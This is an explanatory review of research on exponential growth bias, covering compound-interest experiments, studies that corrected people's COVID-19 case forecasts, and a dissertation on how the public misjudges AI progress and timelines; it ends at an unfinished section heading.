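# Public understanding of exponential technological growth and concern about advanced AI

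## Exponential growth and why people underestimate it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so each increase is larger than the last. Savings in an interest-bearing account grow this way, and so do epidemics in their early weeks. The number of transistors on a computer chip also grew this way for several decades. Many people accept that technology is speeding up but doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world, or think it might but do not see this as a pressing worry. People who expect the transformation soon find this puzzling. They often explain it by saying that humans have no intuition for exponential growth and imagine the future as the recent past plus a bit more.

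People tend to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line, which researchers call exponential growth bias. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) estimates that about a third of Americans show the most extreme form, ignoring compounding altogether. Whether the bias explains how people think about AI is harder to establish. People who are unconcerned about AI may have misjudged its growth, but they may also understand the growth and be reluctant to accept its implications, have reasonable grounds for expecting the trend to break, or have more immediate worries, such as rent or a parent in hospital. Lack of concern may also be less common than it seems, since many surveys find considerable worry about AI.

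### A quantity that doubles every six months

The handiest description of an exponential is its doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Write x₀ for the starting value, T for the doubling time and t for the time elapsed. Then

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months, it doubles twice in one year and reaches 4. In five years, it doubles ten times and reaches 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

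Suppose somebody sees the rise from 1 to 4 in the first year and extends it in a straight line. The line gains 3 a year and reaches 16 after five years, which is too low by a factor of 64. The forecast is fairly close at first. After eighteen months, the line is at 5.5 and the true value is 8, an error most people would forgive. Most of the error builds up late, because half of the five-year total arrives in the last six months.

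How this looks on a chart depends on the vertical axis. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal factors on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis the step from 1 to 4 is as tall as the step from 256 to 1,024. The table gives the heights of the points on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall.

| Years | True value | Line through the first year | Height on a linear axis (mm) | Height on a logarithmic axis (mm) |
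|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 13 | 25 | 80 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 100 | 100 |

On the linear chart, the series looks almost flat for three years and then rises steeply. The steep rise is partly an effect of where the chart ends. If the chart ended at year three and the axis were rescaled to fit, the same rise would appear two years earlier, even though the growth rate is constant. Scientists and engineers prefer the logarithmic chart because it shows the series as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

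Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, who design charts for very large ranges of values, review research on linear and logarithmic axes in *Lost in Magnitudes* (2025) and find problems with both. A linear axis shrinks small values to less than a pixel. A logarithmic axis keeps them visible, but the general public understands it poorly, and people commonly read the space between two major marks as if the scale were linear.

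People extend exponential trends less accurately than linear ones, even when they can see the data on a graph. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, the vertical axis, the amount of noise, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as real data usually are.

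### Half a century of experiments

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) was, as far as Levy and Tasoff know, the first published experiment on the subject. In one task, participants had to extend a yearly series to 1979, its tenth year. Each value was e (about 2.72) times the one before, so continuing the pattern gave e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of participants answered with less than half of that.

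Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted the answers with a simple model in which people continue the series at a constant factor but use only a fraction β of the true exponent. A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that β was typically below 0.2 and that more data points did not help. For a series that doubles each period, a β of 0.2 means that people continue it at about 15% growth per period instead of 100%. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that the error shrank considerably when people saw decreasing series instead of increasing ones, and that about a quarter of them answered correctly when the decreasing series were shown as numbers rather than graphs.

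In 1979 Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported three more experiments in *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem*, and participants again underestimated exponential growth. The title refers to a familiar riddle about a weed that doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30. The weed covers half the pond on day 29 and less than 1% of it on day 23.

The 1975 experiment has since become the standard reference, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers it flawed research that does not deserve that status. Hamann writes that scientists cited it more and more once the pandemic gave them a use for it. More generally, the results of such tasks are hard to interpret. A person who sees five rising numbers and predicts a modest tenth may be bad at exponentials, or may equally suspect that nothing keeps multiplying by 2.7 every year, which is usually true outside the laboratory.

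Levy and Tasoff's study is stronger evidence because it rules out that second reading. They told participants the growth rate and how long it would last, so nobody had to guess whether the trend would hold or work out the rate from a few points. They also paid for accuracy. The 569 participants came from a panel that mirrors the US population, had a week to answer, and could use any calculator or website or get help from friends. In one question, an asset of $100 grew at 10% each period, and participants had to give the fixed sum that would equal its value after 20 periods. The right answer is about $673, but someone who ignores compounding and adds $10 each period gets $300.

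Levy and Tasoff used ten such questions to estimate each person's accuracy on a scale they call α, where 1 means estimating exponential growth correctly and 0 means treating it as linear. A third of the participants scored 0, only 4% scored at or very near 1, and the median was 0.53. Poor arithmetic does not explain the bias, since three quarters of the participants knew exactly what $100 becomes after one period at 4%, and those who missed that question were no more biased than the rest. Scores also did not vary with age, sex or education. Levy and Tasoff then showed 185 of the participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate, right beneath the question. The graph made no detectable difference, perhaps because the people who would have used it were already using something better.

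Quiz questions about imaginary assets prove little about how people behave, but Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman had already linked the bias to people's actual finances in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the paper that brought it into economics. They define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that Berg, Lungu and colleagues also use in their review of later work, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022). Stango and Zinman used the 1977 and 1983 rounds of a large US survey of household finances, which asked people to name the interest rate implied by a loan and its monthly repayments over one year. People named too low a rate in 98% of cases. Those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks, and had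 lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, as Stango and Zinman's theory predicts.

That correlation rests on one unpaid question, and Levy and Tasoff point out that the answer also depends on what people believe about normal interest rates. They repeated the comparison using α. Among 296 participants whose finances were on record, a person with accurate perception had 55% to 90% more in assets than a fully biased person with the same income, age and education. Causation could still run the other way, since people with savings get more practice at compound interest. Still, the bias is associated with people's actual finances, and it probably matters in other areas too.

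### What the bias does to a forecast

The scale α belongs to a formula, and the formula is useful well beyond savings. Take a starting value of 1, a constant growth rate i, and T periods (T now counts periods and is no longer the doubling time). A person with accuracy α perceives the final value as

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

Levy and Tasoff (2012) gave this constant-rate case in a working paper with the same title; the published version states the general rule, in which the rate may change from one period to the next. When α is 1, the second term is zero and the first is ordinary compound growth. When α is 0, the expression reduces to 1 + iT, a straight line. For values in between, it is as though the person had split the growth between two accounts, one that compounds at the reduced rate αi and one in which the money earns no interest.

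After two periods, true growth is 1 + 2i + i², but the biased person perceives 1 + 2i + α²i². The error is only in the last term, the growth on the growth. That term doesn't exist after one period, so the formula gives the right answer whatever α is, which fits the three quarters of participants who got the one-period question right. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, by contrast, people go wrong from the first step.

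The two models also make opposite predictions about quantities that shrink. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps about 59% of its value after five years, but linear extrapolation gives 50%. Levy and Tasoff's formula therefore predicts that people will guess too low here as well, while the older model predicts that they will guess too high. On questions with negative rates, twice as many participants guessed too low as too high.

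Now put the six-month doubling through the formula. The rate is 100% per period and five years make ten periods. With α at 0.5, close to the median American in the study, the result is 1.5¹⁰ + 5, or about 63. The truth is 1,024. A fully biased person arrives at 11, and even someone with an α of 0.9 arrives at 614 and misses 40% of the total. (The questions that Levy and Tasoff quote use rates such as 4%, 10% and 13%, so a rate of 100% stretches their model a long way, and these figures are an illustration.)

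In technology forecasts, the error in timing is more telling than the error in size. The quantity reaches 1,024 after five years. By the formula, the person with an α of 0.5 expects this to take about eight and a half years, and the person with an α of 0.9 expects five years and five months. The fully biased person, who grasps none of the compounding, expects it to take more than five centuries. An enormous error about size can therefore be a fairly modest error about timing if the person grasps some of the compounding.

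The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Doubling every six months is the same growth as quadrupling every year, but with α at 0.5 the formula gives 63 for ten six-month doublings and 105 for five yearly increases of 300%. Over shorter periods, more of the growth comes from compounding, which people underestimate. Levy and Tasoff note that lenders therefore have an incentive to quote rates over short periods, and mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at 1% a day.

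Researchers disagree about the shape of the growth people imagine. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow along a straight line over 40 years. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) found that forecasts of COVID-19 cases made early in the pandemic curved upward, though too little. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) rejected the idea that people imagine an exponential with too low a growth rate, and argued that a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as t² or t³, fits their judgements of rising prices better. The difference matters over long periods. A weakened exponential keeps multiplying by the same factor, so a person who imagines one expects growth to reach a given level late, but does expect it to get there. A polynomial's growth factor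 falls towards 1, so a person who imagines one falls further and further behind in both time and size.

People who knew they had this bias could compensate for it by asking someone or buying a calculator. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether 96 students were aware of their bias. The students answered 32 questions without aids and could earn up to $25, depending on their accuracy on one randomly drawn question. Before answering, they stated how much they would pay to receive the correct answer. Students who got no help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and those with the lowest α tended to be the most overconfident. They also offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, which did not improve their accuracy.

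In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) similarly found, using tasks of varying difficulty, that what people would pay for help with the arithmetic had hardly any relation to how much the help was worth. This poor sense of how much help they need may matter more for public opinion than the bias itself. People who know they are bad at compound growth will defer to a chart or an expert, while those who feel sure of their estimates will conclude that the expert is exaggerating.

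### Moore's law and the "intuitive linear view"

Moore's law is probably the exponential trend the public knows best. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about once a year. He projected that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. At that pace, the number of components grows 32-fold in a decade and about 1,000-fold in two. Moore's law is a measured trend that the chip industry adopted as a timetable, not a law of physics.

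Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, built a general theory of progress on trends like this one. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that technological change as a whole is exponential, and that people miss this because they hold an "intuitive linear view", assuming that the coming decades will bring change at the present rate. He thought this mistake was natural because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. With the six-month doubling, for example, growth is about 12% in the first month, and extending that month's growth in a straight line gives a value only slightly more than 1% too low at the end of the second. Kurzweil forecast that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

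The experiments support the psychological half of this argument. Most people treat exponential growth as at least somewhat closer to linear than it is, and a large minority treat it as fully linear. The experiments cannot confirm the other half, that technology actually grows exponentially. Levy and Tasoff gave participants a fixed growth rate, but a technology has no guaranteed growth rate. "Progress" also has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what would count as 20,000 years of it, and a person can doubt that figure without making an arithmetic error.

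Schonger and Sele (2021), who also study the bias in *Intuition and exponential growth*, caution that most or all of the things people usually cite as growing exponentially run into some limit on their size. Over the long run, a logistic curve may describe them better. This is a type of S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens. If the six-month doubling has a ceiling of 20, it reaches about 3.5 after a year, close to the 4 of the pure exponential, but levels off just below 20 by year five. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first year predicts 13 for year five, while one who fits an exponential to the same year predicts about 500. The intuitive linear forecast is much closer in this case, but neither forecaster could have known from the first year alone which kind of curve they were looking at.

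A low forecast for a technology can come from exponential growth bias or from a considered judgment that growth will slow, and the forecast alone does not show which. To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify the growth rate, as Levy and Tasoff did. A few researchers have since run such a test on AI.

### Awareness, expectation, concern and priority

People discussing the public's views on AI tend to conflate four states of mind. Awareness is knowing that technology accelerates. Expectation is believing that advanced AI, meaning AI at or above human level across most intellectual work, will arrive within a stated time. Concern is saying, when asked, that one is worried about the risks. Priority is how high a person ranks those risks among other problems, or what the person is willing to do about them.

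A person can understand exponential growth without expecting advanced AI, expect advanced AI without worrying about it, and worry about it without making it a priority. An engineer may know the history of Moore's law well and still think that faster chips will not produce a machine that can reason. Kurzweil expects machines to overtake human intelligence and looks forward to it. A nurse may tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI and then, given a list, rank it below the cost of housing and the state of her hospital. Her answers are consistent, because the first question measures how much she worries about AI and the second measures how she ranks it against other problems.

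Exponential growth bias mainly affects how people get from knowing that AI is improving to predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who knows that AI is improving fast but assumes linear progress will expect advanced AI too late, or place it so far off that it doesn't seem worth thinking about. They may then worry less, because few people worry much about events many decades away. But the bias cannot explain why someone who already expects advanced AI within ten years is calm about it. The explanation must be what they think such machines will do, whether they believe anyone can influence the outcome, or what else is on their mind.

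People can worry about AI without having any view of growth rates. They may have seen a film about it, lost work to a program, or come to dislike AI companies. High concern in a survey is therefore not evidence that the public understands exponential growth.

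## Experiments on the spread of COVID-19

If people are calm about a fast-growing problem because they misjudge its growth, correcting that mistake should make them less calm. Psychologists had an unusual chance to test this in March 2020, when known coronavirus infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. Towards the end of the month, one in four Americans still opposed social distancing.

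### Correcting the estimate and asking about lockdowns

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March. Participants first guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days, and they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they did not think the outbreak was small, but they thought it was growing in a nearly straight line. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did. These guesses alone do not separate exponential growth bias from ignorance of the figures, because a person who had missed the news and wrote down five similar numbers would also produce a flat line.

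Next, Lammers and colleagues had a random half of a new group read a three-sentence correction before guessing. These participants read that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, that many wrongly imagine a steady pace, and that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than the control group's (p = 0.001), though still too little. They also supported social distancing more (p = 0.019, meaning that if the correction had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). But the control group wasn't told the doubling time, so support may have risen because the correction contained an alarming fact, not because it improved anyone's reasoning.

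In the last study, all participants read the current number of infections and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. The control group gave only this forecast. The others first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Fifteen days contain five doublings, which multiply the starting number by 32. The group that went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher than the control group's (p < 0.0001) and was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Both groups had the same information, so the difference must have come from making the intermediate estimates.

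Lammers and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates whether an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The result was consistent with higher forecasts leading to higher support (p = 0.011). Other explanations are possible, since people who fill in five numbers also spend longer thinking about an epidemic, and that could itself raise their support.

This is the most direct evidence that correcting exponential growth bias can change opinion. Accepting a lockdown means accepting personal sacrifice, so it is closer to treating a risk as a priority than to telling a pollster that one is concerned. Lammers and colleagues report p-values for the change in support but not its size, which is a serious gap. A p-value of 0.02 suggests that the effect is real, but the shift could be large or only a fraction of a point on the scale. They also measured support right after the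 exercise, so the studies don't show how long the change lasted or whether anybody behaved differently.

### A replication in Germany

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) is the best source for an effect size. It repeated the step-by-step experiment with German students in November 2020. The students forecast about as badly as the Americans had. The researchers had expected a weaker bias because the students had recently taken mathematics at school, and politicians and reporters had been warning them about exponential growth for months.

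Both groups read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. Jäckle and Ettensperger advised the treatment group of 61 to double the number every three days and gave them space for the intermediate values. The control group of 63 got no help. The treatment group's mean estimate was 142% higher than the control group's. Unlike in the American study, the help included a hint about the method, and Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that the hint may explain part of the difference.

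The students then rated four measures on a scale from 1 to 10. Approval of contact restrictions was about 0.8 points higher in the treatment group, which had done two minutes of arithmetic, after allowing for politics, gender, trust and other differences. The group sizes and the p-value of the simple comparison (0.037) imply a modest gap of just under 0.4 standard deviations, assuming a two-sided test. With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 standard deviations.

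Approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-remote schooling did not change significantly. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see how limiting contacts slows a virus, whereas the other measures have less obvious effects or, in the case of masks, the public had already accepted them. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. Testing four outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. The usual strict correction requires a p-value below 0.0125, and their two tests of contact restrictions gave 0.037 and 0.013, both above that threshold. Lammers and colleagues had averaged five measures into one score, which avoids this problem but hides any differences between the measures.

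Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and suspect that 10% to 15% of those participants answered carelessly. Many had entered implausibly high numbers at the first step. Random answers push up the average in such a task, because a guess can be far too high but cannot fall below zero. Lammers and colleagues had recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?*, used the same site in the same month and dropped 400 of 1,198 participants for impossible forecasts, such as a fall in the cumulative number of cases. Carelessness may have somewhat inflated the figure of 173%, but it cannot explain the whole effect on forecasts, since the German students showed an effect nearly as large without the suspicious pattern.

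There seems to have been no other attempt at direct replication. In early 2022, Berg and colleagues searched for research on the bias in infectious disease and found 11 experiments and one survey, which they judged too varied to combine statistically. The claim that correcting the bias changes opinions therefore rests on three experiments. Their results all point in the same direction, but none is strong evidence on its own.

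### Growth rates, doubling times and deadlines

The error depends partly on how the question is asked. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 non-science, non-engineering students at Swiss universities a scenario in which a country has 974 cases. Over 30 days, cases grow by 26% a day to about a million without countermeasures, or by 9% a day to about 13,000 with them.

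Schonger and Sele described the growth either as a daily rate or as the equivalent doubling time, which was three days for the fast outbreak and eight for the slow one. They asked either for the number of cases after 30 days or for the time until cases reached one million. Each student saw one of the four resulting wordings. The students also estimated the benefit of the countermeasures, in cases avoided or in days gained. They worked without calculators and received a flat fee.

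| Wording | Median answer, fast outbreak | Underestimated fast growth | Underestimated slow growth | Underestimated the benefit of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate, number of cases | 15,000 cases | 90% | 65% | 94% |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 256,000 cases | 67% | 41% | 87% |
| Daily rate, time to a million | 30 days | 42% | 54% | 44% |
| Doubling time, time to a million | 30 days | 21% | 28% | 36% |

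For the fast outbreak, the correct answers are about a million cases and 30 days. With a daily rate and a case count, the median student was too low by a factor of more than 60. With a doubling time and a deadline, the median student was exactly right. (If students had merely guessed, with errors equally likely in either direction, about half would count as underestimating, so 21% indicates no general bias towards slow growth.)

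The arithmetic explains much of this. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, and most people can multiply ten by three days in their heads, but raising a daily growth factor of 1.26 to the 30th power is hard for anyone. Asking for time also makes errors look smaller, because an answer that is one doubling too low is off by three days if the question asks for time and by half a million cases if it asks for cases. Giving the doubling time lowered the share of biased answers by more than 20 percentage points, whether Schonger and Sele asked for cases or for time. Asking for time helped far less when the outbreak was slow.

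The students underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease even more often than they underestimated its growth. Among those who estimated the benefit first in the case-count wordings, 66% of those given a daily rate and 76% of those given a doubling time gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two later forecasts. Most of these students therefore undervalued the countermeasures even by their own estimates of growth. Schonger and Sele did not ask whether students supported such measures, so the experiment shows which wording produces accurate beliefs but not which one increases support.

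They asked students what they thought of other people's answers. When the question was about the number of cases, 83% of students who saw a daily growth rate expected others to guess too low, and 90% guessed too low themselves. Among those who saw a doubling time, the figures were 91% and 67%. At least seven in ten students in the daily-rate group must therefore have both expected the error in others and made it. Evidently, knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does not stop a person from doing so.

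Telling people about the bias did help in the American study, but Lammers and colleagues warned their participants just before they guessed and also gave them the doubling time. Schonger and Sele's students had to apply what they knew unprompted, and they answered the question about others only after giving their own estimates. People can also believe the bias exists but feel exempt from it, as the overconfidence in Levy and Tasoff's experiments suggests. The improvements in the pandemic experiments came from a procedure, such as counting doublings, or from a figure that made the procedure easy. Schonger and Sele note that earlier attempts simply to teach people about exponential growth had mixed results.

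### Forecasts and behaviour

People who underestimate an epidemic would be expected to take fewer precautions. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested for this link among 334 people in 43 countries. Participants saw three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and predicted the next two, with a bonus for coming within 5%. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the true counts averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant underestimated growth to the fourth week by 42% and growth to the fifth by 46%.

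People with a larger bias reported somewhat less compliance with safety advice, but the link was weak. In Banerjee and colleagues' preprint, the bias explains at most about 1% of the variation in compliance before adjusting for factors such as age and income. After adjustment, missing all of the growth, compared with having no bias, is associated with a drop in compliance of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. More biased people stayed at home less but, surprisingly, wore masks more. The bias predicted attitudes better than it predicted compliance. More biased people were less troubled by others breaking the rules and more satisfied with their government's response.

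Banerjee and colleagues make no causal claim about compliance, and such a correlation could arise in several ways. For example, people who take an epidemic seriously probably follow the numbers and get better at predicting them by doing so. Only the American and German experiments, which randomly assigned the correction, show that changing people's forecasts can change their opinions.

Banerjee and colleagues randomised how the past counts appeared, and participants who saw plain numbers were less biased than those who saw a graph. Fansher and colleagues, using larger samples of Americans, also found that tables led to more accurate forecasts than line graphs, yet people who saw the graphs were more confident. The familiar steep line graph may therefore be a poor way to correct the bias. Practice helped, however, as people who had seen graphs and repeated the task ten days later improved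 more than newcomers.

### When the curve bent

Participants in these experiments learned to project exponential growth, but then overestimated cases because growth had slowed. Fansher and colleagues first asked for forecasts in late March, and between 77% and 83% of participants guessed too low for each of three dates. For 5 April, the average forecast was 270,000 US cases, and the true count was 341,000. When they repeated the study on 7 April, the average forecast for 16 April was 752,000, above the true count of 678,000. By the article's counts, cases were doubling about every six days at the start of April and every two weeks by the middle of the month.

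Students in the German experiment started from 50,000 cases on 25 March and a doubling every three days, which gives 1.6 million cases on 9 April. Mistakenly assuming linear growth, by adding 25,000 cases every three days, gives 175,000. The true count on 10 April was 506,000, so the exponential answer was about three times too high and the linear answer was about a third of the true count.

The correction still changed how people reasoned from a given growth rate, which is what Jäckle and Ettensperger tested, and approval of one measure rose with it. The American participants made their 15-day forecasts from the same three-day doubling time. In both cases, people learned what follows if the rate holds, but not whether it would hold. Distancing was one reason growth might slow, so a forecast of 1.6 million could be a fair warning about doing nothing even if it was a poor prediction of what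 would happen.

### What the pandemic offered

A forecast about AI may lack several features that made COVID-19 a good subject for correcting misunderstandings of exponential growth. Most of these differences are inferred, because none of these experiments varied them while measuring support for action.

COVID-19 cases doubled in days. Schonger and Sele compared a fast outbreak with a slow one, and more students underestimated the fast one when asked for case counts. But the fast outbreak went through ten doublings in the 30 days and the slow one through fewer than four, so the number of doublings may matter more than the speed. Neither outbreak resembles a technology that doubles over months. A forecast may also move opinion more when it comes due in two weeks than when it comes due in ten years, but this too is an inference.

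A forecast of COVID-19 cases is also a forecast of suffering, because each case is a sick person. Trends in AI are measured in quantities such as computing power or test scores, and someone who extends such a trend perfectly still has to judge whether the result would be good or bad. This difference probably matters a lot, but the experiments did not test it, because they did not compare a harmful quantity with a neutral one.

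Participants in these experiments only had to say whether they approved of a known remedy. The German results are weak evidence that this matters, because approval rose only for the measure with the most obvious effect on the virus, but Jäckle and Ettensperger did not vary how obvious a measure's effect was. There is less agreement on what would help with AI, so a person who accepts an alarming forecast may have no particular measure to support.

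Finally, daily news kept confirming that cases were growing exponentially. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the virus's personal relevance and media presence made people more ready to understand exponential growth, which would explain why their corrections worked when earlier ones had not. They did not test this, and there is some evidence that exposure alone does not teach people to see the growth. Banerjee and colleagues found that the median participant in countries with at least 1,000 cases missed about 57% of the growth, compared with 35% in countries with fewer than 100 cases. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that exposure made people worse at seeing the growth. But the German students had also lived through months of coverage, and those in the control group still forecast badly. News may make people more willing to listen to a correction,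 but they may still need one.

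## Experiments on accepting a growth rate and rejecting its result

In the pandemic experiments, people who worked through the growth properly became more willing to act on it. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Nathan Meikle (2018), then a doctoral student in business at the University of Utah, turned to AI and tested two explanations for why people might be unprepared for it. They may be unaware of how fast AI is advancing because of exponential growth bias, or they may accept the speed but reject the outcome because they dislike it. Psychologists call this second tendency motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true. As far as Meikle knew, nobody had previously studied exponential growth bias about technological progress.

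The dissertation contains six online studies. Between 213 and 909 Americans took part in each, through Mechanical Turk, for 10 to 30 cents.

In 2024, Meikle and Bryan Bonner, who had chaired Meikle's dissertation committee, published a six-page article titled *Unaware and Unaccepting* (the dissertation's title has "or" instead of "and"). The University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, mentions two experiments with several hundred Americans. One reported finding, that people reject unwelcome results even when they chose the growth rate themselves, matches the design of Study 4 in the dissertation. But the release also quotes a question that isn't in the dissertation, about how positive people feel about a future in which AIs equal humans in intelligence, so the article seems to contain at least some new material.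 The release gives no averages, so it doesn't show whether the article repeats Study 4's results or reports a new sample. All the figures below are from the dissertation.

### What people thought computers could do

In September 2017, the 213 participants in Study 1 estimated the year in which computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or had already done it. They could also answer "never". According to Meikle, computers had already done four of the tasks.

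| Task | Year computers did it, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Correctly identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants dated each of these achievements to the future. Meikle had predicted this from exponential growth bias, but the bias isn't needed to explain it. Nobody in the study saw a growth rate or a starting point. Someone who hadn't heard that a program called Libratus beat four poker professionals earlier that year would give a future date no matter how well they understood compound growth. The question's wording also favoured future dates, since it asked people to assume that science would continue without major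 disruption.

Some participants may also have had a higher standard in mind. Meikle's main example for cancer is IBM's Watson, which reportedly recommended the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases. Recommending a treatment for a known cancer is a different task from identifying the cancer.

Four other tasks were to produce music, translations, news articles and computer programs that 100 random people would judge to be as good as human work or indistinguishable from it. The median answers were 2025 for translation and 2030 for the rest, and between 15% and 30% of participants answered "never". Meikle counts these answers as support for his hypothesis, though he also says it was a matter of judgment whether computers could do these things in 2017. Participants also gave a range of years that they were 90% sure of, but Meikle doesn't report those ranges. They would show whether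 the people who answered 2030 were confidently wrong or only guessing.

Study 1 shows that people's knowledge of recent developments was out of date. If they also underestimated future progress, they should have expected human-level AI later than experts did. Study 2 tested this by giving 388 people questions that AI researchers had answered in earlier surveys. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The public's median date for a 50% chance of it was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. The other question was about a computer that could pass for a human in an hour of typed conversation, for which the public's date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The difference was larger for a 90% chance. The public's dates were 2055 for high-level machine intelligence and 2050 for the conversing computer,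 while the experts' date was 2075 for both.

These results went against Meikle's hypothesis, though the comparison is rough. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013 and the public in 2017. The conversation question had gone to only 21 experts, all at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Meikle could not run significance tests because he did not have the experts' individual answers. He also notes that the experts may have been the less accurate group. Still, these answers don't show that exponential growth bias makes the public expect advanced AI too late, although in a small pilot the public predicted a later date for self-driving cars than one expert did.

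The results of the two studies are hard to reconcile with any single view of growth. People in one sample thought computers would need until 2030 to identify cancers, while people in another gave even odds that computers would do most human jobs by 2040. Linear extrapolation from such a low starting point would be unlikely to give 2040. Many participants probably had no trend in mind and picked a year that sounded reasonable.

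### Guessing at compound growth

Study 3 measured exponential growth bias directly. Each of 455 participants imagined a bank that gave them $1 and paid one of six yearly rates of return. They saw the balance after each of the first three years and guessed what it would be after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator or scratch paper. The table shows the median error, which Meikle measured in dollars, beside the correct answer.

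| Yearly growth | Correct answer after 20 years | Median error after 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | $66 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76.1 billion | $76.1 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.66 quadrillion | $3.66 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

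Meikle concludes that people become less accurate as growth rates rise and periods lengthen, but his measure almost guarantees this result. A person who guesses too low can miss by at most the correct answer, which rises from less than $7 to several quadrillion dollars, so even someone who answered zero every time would show the same pattern.

Dividing the error by the correct answer gives a fairer test. After 20 years, the median error is 55% of the correct answer at 10% growth, 76% at 25% and 99% at 50%. Accuracy gets worse over that range, as Meikle predicted, but beyond it the measure has almost no room to rise. The range matters for AI because it includes Moore's law, in which a doubling every two years amounts to about 41% growth a year.

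The median error at 10% growth also suggests how people reached their answers. Somebody who ignores compounding adds ten cents a year, ends up with $3.00 and misses by exactly the median error of $3.73. At 100% growth, people clearly did more than that. Adding a dollar a year gives only $21, but an error of $1.03 million corresponds to a guess of roughly $14,000 to $24,000, assuming the guess was too low, as 92.3% of them were. A dollar that doubles every year passes $16,000 in year 14. A typical guess was therefore about 98% too low, although the dollar would reach that amount only about six years before the end of the period.

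Meikle acknowledges that people who forecast technology can use a calculator. Levy and Tasoff let their participants use one and still found a large bias, so the bias is not in doubt. But a bank account with a guaranteed return has little to do with AI, and Study 3 cannot show that people make the same mistake when they think about AI.

### Overtaking humans and overtaking chimpanzees

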